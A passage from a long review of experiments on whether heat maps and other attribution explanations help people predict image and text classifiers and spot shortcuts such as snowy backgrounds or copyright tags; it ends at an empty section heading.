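Müller, who also led the experiment with fragments of lighthouses and dining rooms, reviewed studies of how heat maps affect people's performance. Earlier reviews had covered every kind of explanation and data, and the two that focused on performance each included only two or three studies of image classification. Müller included only studies that used real attribution methods to explain real neural networks, mostly image classifiers, and that measured people's performance rather than their opinions. The search, in February 2024, produced 68 studies from 52 publications.

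Grad-CAM was by far the most common method, used in 57.4 per cent of the studies. Most participants were laypeople. Experts in the subject of the images took part in 8.8 per cent of the studies and AI experts in 5.9 per cent, so the review offers little evidence on whether heat maps help specialists.

Forty-seven studies compared heat maps with a baseline without explanations:

| Result found somewhere in the study | Number of studies | Share of the 47 |
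|---|---|---|
| No effect | 33 | 70.2% |
| Benefit | 26 | 55.3% |
| Cost | 14 | 29.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one study can contain several results. For example, a study would appear in all three rows if heat maps helped people when the network was wrong, made no difference when it was right, and slowed everyone down.

The shares also do not measure the size of an effect. An improvement of one percentage point counts as much as one of thirty, and a benefit in a single condition counts as much as a benefit in every condition. The 55.3 per cent is therefore not the probability that a heat map will help somebody. Müller warns against reading too much into these figures and does not combine them into an average effect.

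Elsewhere in the review, Müller reports that 55.9 per cent of the 68 studies had a no-explanation condition, which is 38 studies rather than 47. The other nine may have used a weaker comparison, such as random guessing, but Müller does not explain the difference.

### Why the task matters more than the method

Müller divides the tasks by what people judge. In AI-focused tasks they judge the model, for example by predicting its output or looking for its biases. In image-focused tasks they judge the picture, for example by naming a bird or deciding whether a scan shows a tumour. Of the 68 studies, 54.4 per cent used AI-focused tasks, 39.7 per cent used image-focused tasks and the rest used both.

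Heat maps helped more in AI-focused tasks than in image-focused ones, most consistently when people looked for faults or biases. In image-focused tasks, they seldom helped people classify pictures, whether the pictures were easy or hard. Most of the exceptions came from studies that compared people with random guessing or showed them randomly chosen parts of the image. Teaching was a more convincing exception. In two publications, people who saw heat maps while learning to distinguish similar categories did better on a later test.

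When people judged the model, heat maps tended to help more if the model was wrong, because they could show that it had relied on the wrong part of the picture. The maps helped people judge the picture itself only if the model was right, because a correct model can direct attention to the features that matter.

Heat maps can help in one experiment but not another, even when the tasks look identical. In three experiments by Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), participants had to predict a network's output. Heat maps helped when the network had a bias and when it correctly distinguished two similar kinds of leaf, but not when it kept confusing two similar species of fox. Müller's explanation is that heat maps help when knowing which parts of the image the network relied on is enough to answer the question.

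The choice of attribution method seems to matter less. Several studies found that distorting the maps had little effect on performance. Results did differ between explanation methods in 52.9 per cent of the studies, more often than for any other factor. But researchers varied the method in 79.4 per cent of the studies and rarely gave people more than one kind of task, so they had more chances to find differences between methods than between tasks. Some of these comparisons between methods also included explanations other than heat maps.

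Müller's conclusion about tasks is plausible, but it rests mainly on comparisons between studies, which also differed in their images, networks and participants. Müller decided what each task required of people only while reviewing the studies, and acknowledges that these judgements could be wrong. Even the main division, between image-focused and AI-focused tasks, can be hard to apply. In one study, people decided whether a fragment matched the word "lighthouse". In another, they accepted or rejected a network's label for a picture. These tasks have the same structure, but Müller counted the first as image-focused and the second as AI-focused.

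### The quality of the studies

Only 52.9 per cent of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance, even counting those that only stated whether a difference was significant. Müller did not exclude studies for small samples or weak designs, and writes that one could raise concerns about the methods of most. About half of the publications were mainly about a new technique and added an experiment with people.

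These weaknesses affect all the totals. Without a statistical analysis, a reported benefit may be due to chance. A small study may miss a real benefit, so the 33 studies with a null result do not necessarily show that heat maps are useless.

Ordinary heat maps did worse in 76 per cent of the 25 studies that compared them with extended versions or other explanations. But Müller points out that researchers often design such comparisons to highlight the advantages of their own method.

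### Reviews of explanations in general

Later reviews cover explanations of all kinds, so they can only suggest what to expect of heat maps. The most informative is a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which estimates an average effect, as Müller's count could not. It combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which people made decisions with a model's help, and left out studies in which people predicted the model's output.

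The estimates are standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' averages by the spread of individual scores. People who received a model's output and an explanation did 0.52 better than people who had no help, but only 0.09 better than people who received the output alone (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these differences are about 5 points and 1 point. Most of the improvement in the first comparison therefore came from the model's output.

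Even the smaller figure may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, among other things, how researchers had assigned people to groups and whether they had reported results selectively. The average benefit over the model's output alone was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those with a low risk. Explanations that score input features, which include heat maps, had an average benefit of 0.11, not significantly different from other types.

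*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 papers with experiments on explanations, found mainly through a May 2025 search of 20 leading journals and conferences. Only a small portion measured how well people performed a task. Some of those papers reported that explanations improved performance, while others reported no improvement or a decline, which they attributed to causes such as information overload. Many experiments used mock-ups instead of working AI systems so that researchers could control how often the system was right.

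Most of the experiments that measured acceptance found that explanations made people more willing to take a system's advice, which is an improvement only if the advice is good. Müller also cites several studies in which people shown heat maps agreed more with a network but were no more accurate. Researchers often measure trust too, usually by asking people about it. Of the 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), 60 relied on surveys and questionnaires, and the others used methods such as interviews and observation.

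Few papers about explanations include experiments with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a search that found 18,254 papers, of which 128 (0.7 per cent) included some form of human evaluation. The search identified candidates by terms such as "user experiments", so it may have missed studies that used other words.

Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, argues that researchers keep inventing explanation methods but neglect to test whether they are useful, and that simple satisfaction questionnaires are a poor way to fix this. Even a survey of preferences can take a lot of preparation. In a pilot that Stefanowski describes, participants were confused because the three methods drew their maps in very different styles, so the designer had to redraw all the maps in one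 format.

In the final survey, 148 people chose the explanations they thought were best for photographs of well-known animals. ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of an image with learned examples, received 1,045 points. ACE, which identifies recurring visual concepts, received 763, and RISE received 643. The survey did not test whether any of the three helped people understand a network. People's choices were related to the features they considered typical of each animal, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes, so they may have preferred explanations that matched their own idea of the animal, whether or not the network had used those features.

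## Do heat maps help people predict what a model will do?

Heat maps have helped people predict some image classifiers but not others. The benefit was large for a network with a simple bias, small for one that detected cats and horses, and absent for one that confused two species of fox. Experiments with highlighted text have mostly found no clear benefit.

### Cats and horses

Alqaraawi and colleagues trained VGG16, a standard image network, to detect 20 kinds of object, and asked 64 people with a technical background to predict its output. Participants predicted whether the network would label each of seven photographs as containing a cat, and each of seven others as containing a horse. They earned 50 pence for every correct prediction.

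To help participants predict the network's answer, each photograph came with 12 similar ones and the network's answers for those. The network had found the animal in six of these examples, missed one in three, and reported one that wasn't there in three. Half of the participants also saw layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) maps of the examples, but not of the photograph in question. Half of those with maps and half of those without also saw bar charts of the class scores.

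People with maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the answers correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for people without maps (p = 0.045). That is 8.5 correct predictions out of 14 photographs instead of 7.7. The bar charts made no significant difference, and neither maps nor charts affected people's confidence.

Both groups did worse than someone who answered "yes" every time. That strategy would have scored 71 per cent, because the network detected the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four. The comparison between the groups is still fair, because everyone saw the same photographs, but the ten points between 60.7 per cent and a coin toss do not measure how well people understood the network.

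Participants greatly overestimated the network's accuracy. Their predictions implied that it was right 67.3 per cent of the time, but it was right only 42.9 per cent of the time. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 79.4 per cent of its correct detections, 46.9 per cent of its false alarms and 36.7 per cent of its misses. People with maps scored 49.2 per cent on false alarms and 43.8 per cent on misses. If the groups were equal in size, people without maps must have scored about 45 and 30 per cent, so nearly all of the maps' benefit would have come from better predictions of the network's mistakes. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against firm conclusions about particular kinds of outcome, because they did not fully vary the order of the photographs and included none in which the network correctly reported no animal.

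The maps had a much stronger effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. The researchers sorted these into features that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs, fur or a saddle, and general attributes, such as background, colour and image quality. Features that a map could highlight made up 83.9 per cent of those named by people with maps and 54.6 per cent of those named by people without them. For horses, people with maps mentioned legs, outline, tail and belly more often, and colour and background less often.

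A viewer who notices that a map highlights a horse's legs must still recognise legs in other positions and guess how much they matter. The map doesn't show whether hiding the legs would lower the class score by 0.1 or by 0.6. Alqaraawi and colleagues also suspect that maps may lead people to neglect general attributes such as contrast or lighting. When the network had missed an animal, the map usually highlighted very little, because it could not highlight a feature that was absent.

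### How the utility score works

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested six attribution methods on three pairs of classes. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the data from the 723 who passed checks for attention and understanding.

Each participant worked on one pair of classes and was in one of eight groups. Participants studied five photographs along with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs. They did this twice more with other photographs. One group saw no explanations, one saw placebo maps that marked eye-catching areas, and each of the other six saw heat maps from one method. The test photographs never had maps, but participants could look back at the five studied examples during the test.

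Colin and colleagues measured the benefit of each method with the utility score:

utility = accuracy with explanations ÷ accuracy without explanations

A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. For example, Grad-CAM maps of huskies and wolves produced these results:

| Session | With Grad-CAM | Without explanations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.6% | 55.7% | 1.39 |
| 2 | 85.7% | 66.2% | 1.29 |
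| 3 | 84.1% | 62.9% | 1.34 |

The average of the three ratios is 1.34. Colin and colleagues describe the overall score as the area under the curve of these ratios, but a simple average reproduces their published figures.

Grad-CAM's utility of 1.34 on huskies and wolves means that accuracy was 34 per cent higher than without explanations, a gain of about 21 percentage points. The highest possible score depends on how well people do without explanations. They averaged 61.6 per cent on huskies and wolves, so perfect predictions would have scored 1.62. On leaves they averaged 75.2 per cent, so the maximum was 1.33. Comparing utility scores between tasks can therefore be misleading, because a score of 1.34 would have been impossible on the leaves.

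### Wolves, leaves and foxes

The first network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Colin and colleagues took this bias from an earlier study. The second sorted leaves from two plant families with similar outlines, so people had to discover that it relied on finer details, such as the veins or the edge of the leaf. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tests, half of the network's answers were wrong, so someone who always named the right animal would have scored 50 per cent.

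The table gives the utility scores, with a dagger where a method did significantly better than no explanation:

| Maps | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 1.06 | 1.13† | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11† | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20† | 1.13† | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22† | 1.10 | 0.92 |
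| Grad-CAM | 1.34† | 1.10 | 0.90 |

All six methods scored above 1 for the biased classifier and for the leaves, though only three differences were significant in each case. No method helped with the foxes. People without explanations did not learn much about that network either, since they scored 58.8 per cent in both the first and last sessions.

SmoothGrad was the only method with a significant benefit in two tests. Sensitivity analysis tied for the lowest score among the real methods on huskies and for the highest on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that how well a method works depends on the size of the features it has to show. Gradient maps tend to break a large area, such as a snowy background, into scattered specks, so viewers may not realise that the whole area matters. Grad-CAM and occlusion mark large areas clearly but are too coarse to pick out a leaf vein.

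The placebo results make it unlikely that people benefited just from seeing coloured overlays. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used the same procedure with 465 people and found placebo scores of 0.92 for huskies and wolves, 1.00 for otters and beavers, and 0.93 for the two foxes. Placebo maps never improved accuracy by more than 2 per cent in either study.

### Three possible reasons for the failure on foxes

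Colin and colleagues tested three explanations for why maps help with some classifiers and not others. For each explanation, they compared the utility scores with a measured property of the maps.

The researchers first examined faithfulness, because people cannot learn a network's rule from maps that misrepresent it. The deletion test did not show that the fox maps were less faithful than the others. If anything, more faithful methods tended to be slightly less useful, and some of the methods with the best deletion results were among the least useful on huskies and leaves. The insertion test and a third measure of faithfulness did not predict usefulness any better.

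They then considered complexity, since a map may be accurate but too intricate to understand. As a rough measure, they used the size of each map as a JPEG file, because simpler images compress into smaller files. For huskies and wolves, the simplest maps were the most useful. The result for leaves was inconclusive, and the fox maps were not complex enough for complexity to explain why they failed.

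The remaining explanation is that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is, which should matter most when the highlighted parts of the two classes look alike. To test this, the researchers cut out the patches that each method scored highest and used an automatic measure of visual similarity to compare the patches from one class with those from the other. Higher numbers mean more similar patches:

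| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.304 | 0.334 | 0.378 |
| Gradient times input | 0.309 | 0.440 | 0.378 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.411 | 0.388 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.285 | 0.286 | 0.384 |
| Occlusion | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.410 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.241 | 0.312 | 0.380 |

Similarity has a strong negative correlation with usefulness. Every method has a high similarity score on the foxes, where none of them helped. On huskies and wolves, ranking the methods from least to most similar gives almost the same order as ranking them from most to least useful. Grad-CAM has the least similar patches and is the most useful, followed by occlusion, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, with the other two methods last. Colin and colleagues conclude that maps may stop being useful once the similarity passes a threshold, however faithful or simple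 the maps are.

One of their own results does not fit such a threshold. On leaves, Integrated Gradients significantly improved people's predictions, even though its similarity score of 0.411 was higher than any method's score on foxes.

The correlation also rests on only three pairs of classes, which differ in more than similarity. The husky network followed one simple rule that people can put into words. The fox network may not have followed any rule that people could learn from 15 photographs, in which case no explanation would have helped. Separating these possibilities would require an experiment that keeps the same network and photographs and adds information about what the network recognised. Geng and colleagues came close to this by testing methods that show concepts, and none of them beat the baseline on foxes either. But people in that study who saw no explanations already predicted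 about 86 per cent of the answers, which left little room for improvement.

The where-and-what account is therefore a reasonable hypothesis with some support, but the fox results alone cannot establish it. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis that builds on these experiments, treats it as one of two hypotheses. The other is that the problem lies in the networks, because they don't reason about images as people do.

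### When people see the map while they predict

Two studies left the map visible during the test, and in one of them it made people's predictions worse.

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, showed online workers photographs that a network had misclassified. The workers knew the correct label and had to pick the network's incorrect label from five options. Some workers saw only the photograph, while others also saw five heat maps of it: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad, and three from a method that searches for a small part of the image sufficient to preserve the network's output.

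In the first experiment, workers with maps chose correctly 73 per cent of the time and workers without maps 81 per cent. Most people had taken part in both groups, and the groups had seen different photographs. Shen and Huang therefore ran a stricter second experiment, with separate groups and the same 200 new photographs for everyone. The maps again lowered accuracy, from 73 to 63 per cent. The researchers also sorted the photographs by the likely cause of the error:

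| Likely cause of the network's error | Photographs | With maps | Without maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| It considered only part of the object | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| It named another object in the photograph | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| It chose a class that looks similar | 112 | 66% | 84% |
| It relied on the scene, such as a bathroom for "shower curtain" | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| The "correct" label was itself wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

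Only the differences for similar classes and for scenes were significant. Similar classes account for nearly all of the overall drop because they were the most common cause of error. As in the result on foxes, maps did badly when the classes looked alike.

The design of the task may also explain the drop. The four other options were random picks from the network's 1,000 classes, so workers could often find the answer by choosing the option that most resembled the object. This worked 84 per cent of the time when the network had confused similar classes, but the five unfamiliar maps may have distracted them from it. Shen and Huang suggest other explanations: the maps may have been inaccurate, the format may not suit people, or attribution methods may work poorly on images that a classifier gets wrong. They also note that one good map might have worked better than five.

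The other study found a modest benefit. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) asked people which of two labels a network had given to a photograph. The network was wrong on two thirds of the photographs. One group of 76 people saw no explanations. Another group of 66 saw a heat map of the photograph. They also saw two example photographs for each label, which the researchers had selected to be helpful, and heat maps of those examples.

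| | No explanations | Maps and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions when the network was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct predictions when the network was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All correct predictions | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without explanations, people mostly assumed the network would give the same answer they would. Yang and colleagues call this belief projection. This assumption could also explain why participants in the study of cats and horses overestimated the network. Someone who recognised every object and always expected the network to agree would have scored only 33 per cent on this test.

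The explanations made people more willing to expect a mistake, which improved their predictions for photographs the network got wrong and slightly worsened them for those it got right. In one example, the photograph shows a barn, but the map highlights the weathervane more strongly than the building, which suggests that the network might have chosen the other option, "flagpole". Maps helped people most in detecting errors in familiar categories, where they can tell that the highlighted part is a strange choice.

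The comparison in the table cannot separate the effect of the maps from that of the examples. In some of the studies that Müller reviewed, maps made people agree with the network more, so they do not always make people more sceptical.

### Text and tables

Most of the evidence on highlighted text comes from two studies that hid the explanations during at least some of their tests. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested 32 students who had taken a computer science or statistics course. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Another used tabular data, such as a person's occupation, to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

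The students took two kinds of test. For forward simulation, they studied 16 examples with the network's answers and predicted its answers for new inputs. Then they studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the answers for the same new inputs again. For counterfactual simulation, they saw an input and the network's answer, and predicted its answer to an edited version of that input. In a second round, they also saw an explanation of the original answer. The researchers balanced the inputs so that guessing the true label would not help.

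They compared five kinds of explanation. LIME gives the words or table entries with the highest relevance scores. Anchor gives a rule that nearly always leads to the same answer, such as the presence of a certain word. The decision boundary method shows small edits that would change the answer, and the prototype method shows a similar known case. The fifth combined all four. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

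| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Before seeing explanations, students averaged 62.7 per cent on reviews and 70.7 per cent on income. Only LIME's improvement on income was significant (p = 0.014). When Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of test instead, the prototype method significantly improved counterfactual simulation, by 9.5 points. There were 20 estimates, so one might well reach significance by chance.

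The study was also too small to rule out useful effects. Its margins of error were about 9 to 13 points, so LIME could have raised accuracy on reviews by 10 points or lowered it by 8. Some students struggled to remember what they had learned from the examples. Colin and colleagues object that everyone made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so practice may have affected the results. In their own study, they avoided both problems by using separate groups and keeping the examples on screen.

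Two reviews show when word scores help with prediction. The network had judged "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" to be positive, and LIME attributed this to "funny" and "moment". The edited version kept both words, so a reader could infer that the answer would stay positive. LIME and the prototype method together raised the number of correct predictions from three out of six to five out of six. The network had also judged the second review, which called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", to be positive. LIME gave tiny scores to five of its words, three of which were changed in the edited version, and nothing suggested that the answer would become negative. The answer did become negative, and no explanation improved people's predictions.

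In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) gave people a more active way to learn. Participants spent 90 minutes with a model that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. During training, they could edit a review and see how the highlights and the model's answer changed. They saw a test review without highlights after every two training reviews, so they had less to remember.

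The two models were a simple linear classifier and BERT, a neural language model. Highlights did not clearly help people predict either one. Without explanations, people correctly predicted 53.1 per cent of the linear model's answers and 57.1 per cent of BERT's. Showing people the linear model's actual word weights raised their accuracy on that model to only 54.5 per cent. People did pay attention to the highlights, since they made over 40 per cent of their edits in highlighted passages.

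Arora and colleagues argue that prediction is a demanding test, because a person may learn that certain words matter without knowing how they combine. They also asked participants to edit each review so that the model became less confident in its answer, without changing what the review said about the stay. In the tests, people who had seen the linear model's weights lowered its confidence by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 points for people who had not. For BERT, highlights from LIME and Integrated Gradients gave no such advantage.

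A general list of words did help people manipulate BERT. People who saw the word weights of a linear model trained to imitate BERT, along with the words that counted most overall, did significantly better than people without explanations. This suggests that a few facts about a model's general behaviour can be more useful than separate explanations of many decisions, at least for changing the model's answers.

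### Newer models

Few recent experiments have tested whether people can use heat maps to predict what a model will do. Most of the image studies above used convolutional networks, the kind of model Grad-CAM was designed for. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another.

In *AtomEx*, Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) had 30 people predict the answers of three vision transformers using scorecards instead of heat maps. A scorecard gives points for each coloured part that covers enough of the photograph, and the predicted answer is "yes" if the total is high enough. After six worked examples for each model, people correctly predicted 60.4 per cent of the answers. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and perfect use of the scorecards would give 87.5. The experiment had no group that used heat maps and no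 group without explanations, so it shows that people learned something but not whether they learned it from the scorecards.

The evidence on multimodal models, which handle both images and text, is older. Arora and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which heat maps did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about pictures, even though the maps remained visible during the test.

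Research on large language models has moved towards explanations in words, and often towards replacing human participants with language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) includes human users, along with language models acting as judges, but gives them the model's own verbal explanations instead of relevance scores. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) turns relevance scores into sentences about the most important evidence, but another language model makes the predictions. Those predictions improved most when the explanation pointed to a whole sentence of the input, and very little when a fluent rewrite presented the top-scoring evidence.

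Using a language model as the predictor is cheap and makes large experiments possible, but its success may have little to do with whether people would understand the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that these simulators can also predict correctly without using the explanation. When that happens, a correct prediction isn't evidence that the explanation helped even the simulator.

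## Do heat maps help people find faults in a model?

Heat maps can help people notice that a model relies on the wrong part of a picture, such as the background or a printed mark. They are much less helpful for finding other kinds of fault, and people who see a suspicious map often hesitate to reject the model. In Müller's review, maps helped most consistently when people searched for faults and biases, but some of the best-known tests have had disappointing results.

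Most of these tests concern shortcuts, also called spurious correlations. A shortcut is a cue that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to it. A model that has learned one can do well on test pictures from the same source and fail on pictures from other sources.

### Snow and copyright tags

The most famous example is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built it for an experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

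The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, but the classifier had called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again:

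| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The experiment had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Twelve students had already thought of the snow, and hearing the same questions again may have made others look harder. But a second look probably doesn't account for the whole rise from 12 to 25. Colin and colleagues had a control group, and several kinds of heat map helped people predict the decisions of a husky classifier with the same bias.

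Ribeiro and colleagues also tested explanations of text, with crowdworkers who were not experts in machine learning. A classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, partly by clues such as header information and authors' names. It was right on 94.0 per cent of test posts from the same newsgroups but only 57.3 per cent of web pages on the two subjects. A second version, trained without many of those clues, was right on 88.6 per cent of the posts and 69.0 per cent of the web pages. Anyone choosing by the newsgroup results would have picked the worse classifier, but crowdworkers who saw the highest-scoring words for a few posts were good at picking the better one.

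Other crowdworkers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. After three rounds of marking and retraining, each taking less than four minutes, the new classifiers did much better on the web pages. People don't need technical knowledge to see that a fragment of a header has nothing to do with religion. These experiments also lacked a group without explanations.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to find a shortcut that nobody had planted. They compared a neural network with an older type of classifier, both of which recognised horses accurately in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The maps highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the older classifier they highlighted a corner of the picture that contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

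The researchers then tested their suspicion by cutting out the tag, which greatly reduced the older classifier's confidence in "horse" but hardly affected the neural network. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". They call this Clever Hans behaviour. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) explains that Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the questioners' facial expressions.

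The discovery shows that experts can use heat maps to find a real fault, but not that they usually will. Lapuschkin and colleagues at first missed another fault in the same project. The neural network accepted only square pictures, so they had padded the rest at the borders. In the aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. They found the fault only after software had grouped the maps by similarity and the aeroplane maps had split into unusually distinct groups. They may have missed it earlier because a strip of blue next to an aeroplane looks like sky.

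### Four faults in a dog classifier

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80 per cent had some experience of machine learning. For each model, they saw photographs of four dog breeds with the model's answers and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether it was ready to sell. The maps came from sensitivity analysis, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. Besides a sound model, the participants judged four faulty cases:

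- **Shortcut:** each breed had its own background in the training photographs, such as a canyon for beagles, and again in the test.
- **Wrong labels:** the researchers had assigned the training labels at random.
- **Re-initialised weights:** random numbers had replaced the weights of the last layer.
- **Unfamiliar inputs:** a sound model had to classify breeds that were not in its training data.

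In the last three cases, participants rejected the models mainly because they could see that the answers were wrong. They rarely gave the maps as their reason, so the maps did little to expose these faults.

The shortcut was different. The test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training photographs, so the answers would have given little away. Most participants said that the map had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected, which means that they had noticed the symptom. Even so, they rejected this model less firmly than the other faulty ones, and their average ratings depended on the attribution method:

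| Maps | Sound model | Model with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

People who saw Integrated Gradients maps rated the faulty model slightly higher than the sound one. The other two methods did much better, but the study had no group that saw only the answers, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the maps.

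A separate analysis suggests that heat maps could hardly have helped anyone detect wrong training labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, once with correct labels and once with a tenth of the labels switched. They compared the two networks' maps of the mislabelled pictures. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the attribution method. The maps may be similar because a network that has learned to label a certain dog as a bird can still base that label on the part of the picture showing the dog.

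### When nobody says what to look for

The shortcut in a real model is usually unknown. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated dog classifiers on the same five-point scale.

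This time there was a control condition in which people saw only the model's answers. The other conditions added SmoothGrad maps, the training pictures that had most influenced an answer, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects a class. The median ratings were:

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
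|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. Been Kim, who led the development of TCAV, is a co-author of the study. The median rating for the faulty model was 3 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 with answers alone. The maps seem to have raised some doubt, but 3 is the middle of the scale and does not amount to a recommendation against selling the model.

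Adebayo and colleagues also measured how clearly the maps showed three shortcuts: a printed tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the shortcut. The results for dog photographs, again with 1 for identical pictures, include a model that had learned to ignore the tag:

| Method | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag | Model relies on the blur |
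|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.31 |

The maps highlighted the tag about equally strongly whether or not the model used it, so a viewer could easily conclude that a sound model relied on the tag. The difference was larger on X-rays of hands, where these methods scored 0.65 to 0.67 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.56 for the one that did not. The maps barely highlighted the blurred background, even when the model depended on it.

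Heat maps can also miss a shortcut that developers don't know about, because a map can only highlight what is in the picture. Suppose a model for diagnosing arthritis relies on a hospital's tag in X-rays. A map can highlight the tag only if the developer examines an X-ray that has it and requests a map for the class associated with the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of ordinary pictures from sound and faulty models and concluded that the maps would not reveal the fault. Their figures are less clear, because for the tag on hand X-rays, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39 for the three methods above. That is weak by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But a developer normally has no sound copy of the model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and proposes a different measure, arguing that some methods may be able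 to reveal unknown shortcuts.

### Picture or caption?

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), the TCAV paper, describes an experiment in which heat maps failed at what should be an easy task. The researchers trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption printed on it. For one network the caption always matched the picture, and for the others it was wrong some or all of the time. To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers tested them on photographs without captions. All of the networks had used the picture more than the caption to recognise cabs.

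Fifty crowdworkers then looked at heat maps from two of the networks, made with SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. After seeing four photographs and their maps, they rated how important the picture and the caption had each been to the model. They identified the more important one only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The two methods never both gave people the right impression. People were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right.

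People only had to say which part of the image the network had used, so the maps' failure to show properties such as colour doesn't explain the problem. One possible reason is that these two methods may produce the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues measured, highlighting printed text whether or not the network uses it. Another is that the caption and the object both light up, so the viewer has to weigh a small, bright area against a large, paler one. With the husky classifier, by contrast, people only had to notice that the snow mattered at all.

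The experiment covered only two attribution methods and three classes, and the paper was written to promote an alternative. Even so, the result is a strong reason to be cautious about using heat maps to decide which of two cues matters more.

### Why a wrong place is easy to see

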